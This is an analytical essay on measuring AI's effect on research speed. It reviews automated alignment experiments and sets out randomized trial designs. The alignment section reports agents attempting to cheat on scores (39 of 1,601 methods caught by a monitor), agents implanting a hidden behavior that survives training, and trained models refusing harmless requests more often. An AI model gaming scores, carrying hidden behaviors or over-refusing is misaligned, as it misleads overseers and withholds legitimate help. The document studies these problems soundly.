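Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If coding was about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30%. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. This is a rough estimate, because the 2.8 figure comes from the 180% increase at the top of the range, and programmers may be splitting the same work into more pieces or putting more into each release. Still, measuring only coding activity would have overestimated the rise in finished software several times over, and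 release counts alone would not have shown that downloads failed to rise correspondingly.

### Finding queues without timing discoveries

Surveys and usage records are well suited to finding out how people spend their time and where work piles up. They also produce results quickly. Anthropic published its results five weeks after the last session it analyzed, while a study of citations or drug approvals takes years. If 41% of scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a funding agency has good reason to consider paying for laboratory capacity before buying another tool that suggests ideas. At OpenAI, the low success rate on serving code suggests that this work will still need human effort.

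Surveys and records of AI use are much less useful for estimating an end-to-end speed-up, partly because researchers who use AI differ from those who don't. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in early 2026 and found that researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents. Users also posted more working papers, but researchers at top universities would probably have posted more even without the agents.

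The records also omit the work before and after an AI session. If a chemist uses Claude to analyze a month of measurements in an afternoon, the log covers that afternoon but not the month in the laboratory, the wait for a reviewer's comments or another group's attempt to repeat the result. Linking sessions to later papers would fill some of these gaps, but Anthropic deliberately kept no hypotheses, datasets or unpublished results, so it can't tell from its records which project a session belonged to. Scientists would have to agree to such a link, and many would reasonably refuse to let an AI company follow their unpublished work.

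## Automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, for example by not deceiving their users. Like other AI research, it happens mostly on computers, so agents can do much of it. OpenAI is automating research partly because it hopes this will help solve alignment, and its agents now complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them. In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, agents scored far higher than human researchers on alignment problems. It is much harder to tell whether those scores will lead to safer models.

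Alignment researchers ultimately need to know how models will behave once people are using them, and how later, more capable models will behave. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can't safely find this out by releasing a possibly dangerous model and watching what it does. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about that behavior. Proxies also miss any failure that nobody has thought to test for.

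In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were designed to measure hacking skill, but they also produced evidence about alignment.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Anthropic's April experiment was about how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the task without copying the mistakes. The usual measure of success is

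performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak labels, and "ceiling" is its score after learning from correct ones. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25.

Calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, which would not exist for questions that no person can answer. Researchers can therefore use the PGR in the small version of the problem but not in the situation that version represents.

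The students and teachers in the experiment were small open models from the Qwen family, and the task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and AI costs. With the accuracies in the example above, raising the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

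The agents started with the researchers' code and had about seven times as many working hours, assuming the researchers worked eight-hour days. They could also invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. Still, the researchers' result of 0.23 was probably not due to carelessness, because EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had tried several changes to weak-to-strong training on other open models, and most of them didn't help.

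The experiment doesn't measure task speed-up, because the researchers never reached 0.97 and nobody knows how long they would have needed. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, 800 hours of human work would have cost $120,000.

People also contributed to the agents' result by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. A few sentences of human guidance may therefore have improved the result considerably, although this comparison involved only one team of agents with directions and one without.

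### From chat data to a production model

The agents never received the correct labels for the test examples, some of which came from datasets not used in training. But they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. After hundreds of submissions, the highest score is likely to reflect luck as well as the quality of the method.

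New tasks are a better test, so Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics and computer code. They let themselves adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PGR of 0.94 | PGR of 0.75 |
| Coding | PGR of 0.47 | Made results worse |

Even 0.47 was about twice the human baseline, so the best method clearly generalized to some extent. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

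The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system, and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model.

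This method corrects the teacher's mistakes by comparing the teacher's labels with how strongly the untrained student prefers one response to the other. Wen and colleagues say it failed on the production data because those preferences were too weak to correct much. They had measured the preferences by making the student answer "A" or "B" immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. A single trial of one method can't show which explanation matters more.

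### Ten kinds of misbehavior

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) gave agents the broader task of reducing ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, privacy violations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip and could not copy a stronger model's answers.

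Each method is scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closes. If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and training raises this to 90%, the method closes 75% of the gap. The agents had three to five benchmarks per failure, and the study combined the scores on these with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks therefore gets 40%, rather than the ordinary average of 57%. This makes it hard to get a high score by doing well on only some of the benchmarks.

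Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat on the score in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher if the monitor missed some.

The gains also appeared outside the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they reduced misbehavior in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations and tests another over several turns. Petri is the most convincing test because the researchers didn't use it to choose these methods. It isn't fully independent, because the model that ran the audits and judged the answers was also a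 Claude model.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. Chen and colleagues gave one team only a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse.

The audits also suggest that moving from the middle to the top of the agents' ranking may achieve little. Petri rated the untrained model 7.5 for deception on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, a difference that is not statistically significant. The results for prompt injection were similar. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the gains stop or just get smaller.

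Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Methods had to pass checks of general ability, but the samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method closed much more of the gap than the method the researchers accepted, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

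### A contest with unequal attempts

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is an average across six researchers' proposals, and the 85% is an average of the agents' final results over several runs. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal would then have closed roughly 62% to 71% of the gap, depending on which run is used for the comparison and whether "20%" means percentage points.

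The agents made about 150 attempts per failure and got a score after each one, while the researchers proposed about four ideas per failure and never saw how they performed. If human and agent ideas were equally good, with scores that varied by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 150 ideas would score about 26 points above the average and the best of four about 10 points above it. The agents' best idea would therefore score about 16 points higher just because they had more attempts, even if they learned nothing from them.

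Feedback would probably have helped the researchers a lot. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the ability checks. Someone who had seen that result could have tried a gentler version of the method an hour later. Chen and colleagues see the contest as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They don't treat it as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI use, not counting the chips, so 150 attempts are affordable.

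A fairer comparison would give researchers the same chips and 48 hours as the AI, and a score after each attempt. It would also give them coding agents, which researchers now use. This would show what full automation adds, which the published comparison can't.

Chen and colleagues ran one well-matched test of human ideas. They started 30 agent runs from a researcher's proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. The April directions were useful because they kept the agents from all doing the same thing, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the April one. In August, giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests) made the search more varied only for about the first 20 methods.

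The need for human ideas may also depend on the task, and people may still contribute most by choosing what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal when agents were creating benchmarks, particularly for coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents already had benchmarks and mostly improved known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

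### An early version of Opus 4.8

The August study also included a test on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tried to improve it and tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

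This result is better than the one on Sonnet 4, but the comparison with the released model is generous. Sonnet 5 used Petri audits to guide its search, and the 65% is a score on those same audits. Some of that score could come from picking the luckiest of 50 attempts. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment-related data. The production procedure has to address more than the study's ten failures, so the ratio of training examples doesn't compare two ways of doing the same job.

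Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. A developer would need to know this before using the method, because later training could undo the gain.

### Replications and other groups' results

Anthropic released the code for both studies, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of either. Neither study reports that Anthropic has used an agent's method in a released model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. It came from the same Anthropic fellowship program, so it isn't independent support.

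The most useful outside evidence comes from the research group Arcadia Impact, which describes three of its own projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). Each project used a team of four to six Claude agents. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. The score turned out to be useless because their first methods already got the maximum. They then designed harder tests and found a method that worked. In the least successful run, the agents were supposed to gather evidence for an essay, with AI judges scoring the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed. Three projects can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that agents can do worse with a poor score than with no score at all.

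When Arcadia repeated the last two projects, the new agents used much the same strategies and made the same kinds of mistakes. A matching result from a second run by similar agents is therefore weak evidence that a finding is right.

Arcadia's researchers also had trouble judging the runs. In one project, a researcher who knew the task well thought all the agents had stayed on track, but some had not. In another, a researcher dismissed a run that contained some real work. But Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking their agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. This may be because they had a clear score and a few winning methods to examine, while Arcadia was trying to understand whole runs. Checking could become the bottleneck if it takes as long as it did for Arcadia.

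### The case for starting with problems that have a score

Wen and colleagues argue that alignment has more promising ideas than people to test them. The time researchers spend on well-defined problems leaves them less time for vague ones that need human judgment. If agents take over the well-defined problems, researchers could make faster progress on the vague ones, even if agents never work on those.

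Progress on well-defined problems could also make less well-defined ones easier to measure. A weak-to-strong method that worked on many subjects might help train agents to judge research plans, which have no answer key. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) similarly suggests using automated experiments to improve how alignment research is evaluated, including ways to detect a model that is hiding its aims.

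The results so far give this argument some support. The agents' methods worked on withheld tests, larger models and open-ended audits, which would not have happened if the agents had only learned to do well on particular benchmarks. Deception and jailbreaks already affect people who use AI, so reducing them is worthwhile even if it doesn't help with future systems.

### When the score improves but the problem remains

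Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry that automated research could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a model is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment the correction might come only after a dangerous model is in use.

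They also warn about combining evidence that shares a weakness. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each test it. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, which would let any model pass. After ten passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is then about 17%. More studies of the same kind would hardly lower that chance, and agents can produce such studies very quickly.

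A reader's comment on a forum post of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares the problem to crashes in which aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot worked exactly as specified. No amount of testing against the specification would have revealed the fault, which was in how pilots and the automation worked together. Similarly, an agent given a list of ten failures will not discover that the list is missing one.

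Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. Testing for those would take far longer than 30 minutes, so alignment could fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The first version of their study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the evidence better.

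The two cases are partly compatible. The experiments are good evidence that agents can quickly improve a model's behavior on failures that researchers already know how to measure. But they provide almost no evidence about the failures that most worry Bowkis and colleagues, and a higher score on the same ten would not change that.

### What a validated result would be

For a known failure, a validated result would be a training method that makes a model misbehave less in real use without making it much less helpful. Before the result counted as validated, another group would have to reproduce the effect on models and tests that the agents never had access to, and the effect would have to last through the rest of the model's training.

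The developer could then train two versions of the model, one with the new method and one without. If both were safe enough to release, the developer could randomly assign users to one or the other, and reviewers who didn't know which version produced each conversation could count the failures. If the method halved the rate of a failure that otherwise happens once in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 4.7 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a widely used chatbot if the reviewers can recognize the failure.

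Audits before release are much too small to rule out rare failures. In runs on larger open models, Chen and colleagues audited each candidate in 548 conversations. A model with no failures in 548 typical conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.55%. At a million conversations a day, that would be about 5,500 failures daily.

To test whether a method prevents failures that nobody has a test for yet, researchers could choose the method now, train a model with it, and wait for others to discover new kinds of misbehavior. If that model showed fewer of them than a similar model trained without the method, this would be evidence that the method does more than fix failures that were already known. Anthropic plans to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behavior, in addition to its existing reports, and this could supply some of the new cases.

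Any such result would apply to the models researchers had tested. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* proposes repeating important safety experiments on each new model, because a finding about one model may not hold for the next. Unlike a mathematical proof, which stays valid once checked, an alignment method would need a new check with every generation of models.

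## How to measure the time to a validated result

None of the studies so far has timed research from question to validated result and compared it with similar research done without AI. Such a study is possible, but it would have to follow whole projects to the end, and in slow fields it would be very large.

### What to time

A whole project is the natural unit for measuring how soon a result arrives, because time saved on a single task may be lost waiting in a later queue. If AI changes which projects people start or abandon, it is better to compare how many validated results each laboratory produces in a year. Individual candidates, such as molecules, are useful for comparing how well AI and people choose what to test.

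People also share what they learn, and they carry it between projects. A biologist who picks up a trick from AI on one project will use it on the next, even if that project is supposed to be done without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises matching the unit of randomization to the way effects spread. If everyone in a laboratory works closely together, the whole laboratory should be randomized as one unit.

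Researchers have to define a validated result before the trial starts. They could, for example, require that a second laboratory reproduce the finding with an effect at least half as large as the original. The people who decide whether a result qualifies shouldn't know which group produced it.

The clock should start when a team registers its question, just before random assignment determines whether it gets AI, and stop when the result passes the validation test. Starting later can greatly understate the time taken. If a team adopts AI two years into a project and finishes a year after that, counting from the adoption date makes a three-year project look like it took one year.

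The trial also has to record costs, including computing and the hours people spend checking AI output. Suppose a laboratory with AI produces 12 validated results a year for $1.2 million, while one without it produces 10 for $1 million. The first is 20% faster, but each result costs $100,000 in both, and the second laboratory might have done as well by hiring more staff.

### Randomizing projects

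Wang and colleagues showed that projects can be randomly assigned on a large scale. They randomized 34,340 preprints and emailed AI feedback to authors in one group. They randomized separately within 150 fields so that neither group could end up with most of the papers in a field such as physics. They excluded 3,320 of the preprints because authors had revised them before the feedback went out, so it could not have influenced those revisions.

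Their main outcome was a revision within a month, but a research funder could use the same design to measure validated results. The funder could approve 400 grants as usual, give a random half of the teams an AI agent and a computing budget, and follow all 400 until their results passed or failed an agreed test.

### Staggering the rollout

An organization may be unwilling to deny half its laboratories a tool it expects to help. It can instead give the tool to all of them one after another, in random order, which is called a stepped wedge design (Brown and Lilford, 2006, *The stepped wedge trial design*). During the rollout, the laboratories still waiting serve as the control group. The analysis has to compare laboratories at the same date, because other things that affect their speed also improve over time.

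The Gambia introduced infant hepatitis B vaccination this way between 1986 and 1990. Peto, Mendy and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B*, report that the country was divided into 40 areas that started at different times. About 59,000 of the 125,000 infants in the study received the vaccine. A child's date and place of birth determined the child's group, so researchers could still compare the groups 20 years later.

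Research projects are harder to separate into those that use a new tool and those that don't, because a team will want to use it on its old projects too. A trial of remote specialist care for pressure ulcers, *Pressure ulcer multidisciplinary teams via telemedicine*, had a similar problem, since 49 of the 91 ulcers identified before the new care began were still being treated when it started. An analysis can count the time before the switch as control time and the time after it as treatment time, but a five-year project that finishes a month after the laboratory gets AI would then count as finishing in treatment time, even though the AI probably contributed little.

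### Testing candidates without labels

In a third design, researchers put candidates chosen by AI and by people through the same experiments, without telling the testers who chose which. Si and colleagues did this with research ideas. They also had reviewers rate how faithfully people had carried out the ideas, and the ratings were nearly the same, at 6.4 out of 10 for the AI ideas and 6.5 for the human ones.

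CACHE, a series of drug discovery competitions, is an example of shared laboratory testing. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 teams chose 1,739 molecules that might bind to a coronavirus protein. One supplier made all the molecules, which then went through the same series of binding tests. Only 28 (1.6%) advanced to a second round, in which teams chose similar molecules to check that the first binding signal was real.

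The organizers had asked for a new type of molecule, but 27 of the 28 imitated a known one, and the second round did not confirm the exception. The count of successes is 28 if success means binding in the first round, and zero if it means a confirmed binder of a new type. This is a good reason to define success before anyone sees the data.

CACHE compares computational methods with one another, not AI with people. Seventeen of the 23 teams used machine learning, but only three of the seven best did. The teams chose their own methods, so this difference may be due more to the teams than to machine learning. In a separate exercise, CACHE asks every team to predict the hits in one combined library without seeing the results. Adding chemists who work without AI, and some random picks, would turn this into a test of AI against people.

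To measure time as well as the quality of the choices, the organizers would have to record how long each selection took, then test the entries on each list in ranked order until one was a confirmed hit.

### Unfinished projects

Many projects will still be running when a trial ends. If four of ten projects have finished after three years, the average time of those four underestimates the average for all ten. Leaving out the other six discards the information that each takes more than three years.

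Time-to-event analysis keeps that information. For each month, it divides the number of projects that finish by the number running at the start. The result is the hazard rate, so if four of 100 running projects finish in a month, the rate is 4% a month. A project that is unfinished when the trial ends counts as running until then and is called "censored", meaning that only its minimum duration is known.

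The hazard ratio is the rate at which running projects finish in the AI group divided by the same rate in the control group. If 4% of running projects finish each month with AI and 2% without it, the hazard ratio is 2. If those rates stay constant, the typical project also takes half as long with AI. When projects become more likely to finish as they get older, a smaller speed-up can produce the same ratio. On one common curve for durations (a Weibull curve with a shape of 3), the hazard ratio is the cube of the speed-up, so finishing 1.26 times as fast gives a ratio of 2. A trial should therefore report typical durations as well.

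Whether to treat an abandoned project as censored depends on why it was abandoned. Of the 66 people who signed up to carry out ideas for Si and colleagues, 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the other 22 stopped for personal reasons. An analyst could reasonably treat those 22 projects as censored, because the reasons for stopping had little to do with the idea. But the project with the vague idea was a failure, and more time would not have changed that. If AI led teams to abandon hard projects sooner and the analyst treated those as censored too, AI would appear to speed up research without producing any more results.

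### How many results a trial needs

The precision of the hazard ratio depends mainly on how many projects reach a validated result. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance level, Schoenfeld's formula, which appears in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, becomes

validated results needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

where HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 2 requires about 66 validated results across both groups, and a ratio of 1.5 requires about 191. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises these numbers to 111 and 324.

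In the pressure ulcer trial, too few ulcers healed to give a precise estimate. Fewer than 100 healed, and the hazard ratio for healing was 1.48, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 2.78. The new care may have sped up healing a lot or slowed it slightly.

A trial needs more projects than results, because some projects won't finish in time. The table shows roughly how many it needs if it follows each project for three years, assuming constant rates and that every project would eventually succeed.

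| Typical time to a result without AI | Hazard ratio of 2 | Hazard ratio of 1.5 | Hazard ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70 | 210 | 1,050 |
| 5 years | 145 | 475 | 2,580 |
| 10 years | 250 | 840 | 4,630 |

A trial with about 200 projects is realistic in software or machine learning, where many results take less than a year. The figures for slow fields are too optimistic, because few drugs, for example, could get from a question to a successful Phase 3 trial in three years, even if the work went quickly.

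Failures increase the number of drugs needed. *Compression therapies for venous leg ulcers* describes a trial designed to detect a ratio of 1.33, which required 194 healed ulcers per group. The researchers expected about 96% of ulcers to heal within a year, so 225 patients per group were enough. But only about one in 16 drugs that enter Phase 1 gets through all three phases, so 191 successes would require about 3,000 drugs, roughly five times as many as the comparison of Phase 2 success rates would need.

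Very large effects would be easy to detect, though. The formula gives only about six results as the number needed to detect a hazard ratio of 10. It is unreliable for such small numbers, but a few dozen results would be plenty. If AI made research in some field ten times as fast, a modest trial could show it, provided the trial lasted long enough for the faster projects to finish.

### A registered trial with economists

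Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered a two-year trial of a tool that gives researchers detailed feedback on their papers. They originally planned for 128 participants. According to the April 20 version on the AEA RCT Registry (2026), they now plan to enroll 504 PhD students and economists within five years of their doctorate, and they have moved the start from February to May 11, 2026.

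The trial will count working papers, submissions, invitations to revise a paper for a journal, and desk rejections, where an editor turns down a paper without sending it to reviewers. These outcomes come later than hours saved on a task, and journal editors probably won't know who had the tool. The outcomes are still proxies for a validated result, because a paper can get past an editor and be wrong.

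The trial tracks outcomes for 24 months, but the control group gets the tool after 12. The second year will therefore compare people who have had the tool for longer with people who have just received it, which could hide a lasting benefit. The first year gives a cleaner comparison, but a year is a short time to produce an economics paper. Members of the control group may also use general-purpose LLMs, so the trial measures what this tool adds to those LLMs, not the effect of AI overall.

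A secondary outcome is a quality score from the tool's own "Editor Agent". People who have followed the tool's advice for two years should score well even if their research is no better. The registration sensibly describes the score as a measure of "algorithmic compliance", not scientific validity.

A trial could measure speed with the same participants if each named one paper at the start and the researchers recorded when it first received an invitation to revise. To detect a hazard ratio of 1.5, about 38% of the 504 papers would have to receive an invitation. Detecting a ratio of 1.2 would require about 945 invitations, which is more than the number of papers.

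### When the tools change and the control group uses AI

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how LLMs affect people's performance for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a study led by the research organization RAND. The study covers 16 such trials, with a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size could produce the 66 results needed to detect a ratio of 2 only if most participants finished.

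While the trial was in preparation, one expert noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. The experts suggest that developers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. This would work well for an eight-week trial, but in a three-year trial the model would be obsolete long before the end. A three-year trial would do better to give the treatment group the best available tools, update them for everyone on the same day, and record each version. The comparison would stay fair, but the result would describe the effect of access to a changing set of tools rather than the effect of a particular model.

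METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting participants as new models come out. Researchers could then estimate the effect separately for people who joined at different times, though each group would need enough results of its own.

Keeping AI away from the control group is harder. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest restricted laptops, monitoring, and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI. These measures could work for a few weeks, but few scientists would accept them for years. METR already had trouble recruiting programmers willing to do half their tasks without AI.

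A trial needs to be much larger if many people in the control group also use AI. Suppose AI doubles the rate at which projects finish, and 60% of the control group uses it, compared with 90% of the treatment group. The groups' average rates are then 1.6 and 1.9 times the rate without AI, so the hazard ratio is only about 1.19. Detecting it takes roughly 1,000 validated results instead of 66. A more practical trial would compare ordinary chatbots with something much more powerful, such as a team of agents with a large computing budget and an engineer to run it.

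### Checking early markers

When results take decades, researchers have to rely on a marker they can measure sooner. The Gambian vaccine trial ultimately aimed to find out whether vaccination prevents liver cancer, which usually develops decades after infection. When Peto and colleagues tested participants at about age 20, 0.8% of the vaccinated group had a current infection, compared with 12.4% of the unvaccinated group, a reduction of 94%. But 27% of the vaccinated group had been infected at some point, compared with 56% of the unvaccinated group, so using any past infection as the marker would have shown a reduction of only about half.

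Current infection is the better marker because chronic infection is what leads to liver cancer, though it has not replaced liver cancer as the final outcome. Researchers expected a significant difference in cancer rates to appear from 2017, but in 2022 the review *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* noted that they had yet to report the results.

AI research has few markers with this kind of support. Reviewers' scores for research ideas, for instance, poorly predicted how the finished projects would do. A marker also has to stay reliable when researchers use AI. If AI raises the number of submitted papers from 100 to 150 but lowers the share that replicate from 60% to 40%, counting submissions would show a 50% gain even though the number of papers that replicate stays at 60.

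To check a marker, researchers could follow a random sample of projects from both groups to the end, including those that look unpromising. They would need to repeat this in several trials to see whether tools that improve the marker more also produce more validated results. This takes years, but once a marker passes, later trials in the same field can be much shorter.

Long follow-up also depends on good records. Peto and colleagues could reliably match infant vaccination records to only 28% of the young adults they recruited. A trial of AI tools should keep a permanent record of which projects had access, which models they used and what happened to each project.

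### Results that companies keep private

Much of the most useful data belongs to companies, which have little reason to publish failures. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published and four were under review, but the teams did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns.

Before a trial begins, researchers can negotiate the right to publish its results, though this is difficult if they depend on the company for access to its models. A public registry entry at least shows that a trial took place. For drug candidates, companies could give an independent body a dated list of every project at the start, with the details sealed for several years. The body could publish how many projects succeeded and failed without revealing the molecules.

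Companies could also contribute at little extra cost when they introduce a new tool. One of the experts pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If a company chose at random which laboratories got it first and agreed to report every project, the rollout would serve as a randomized trial.
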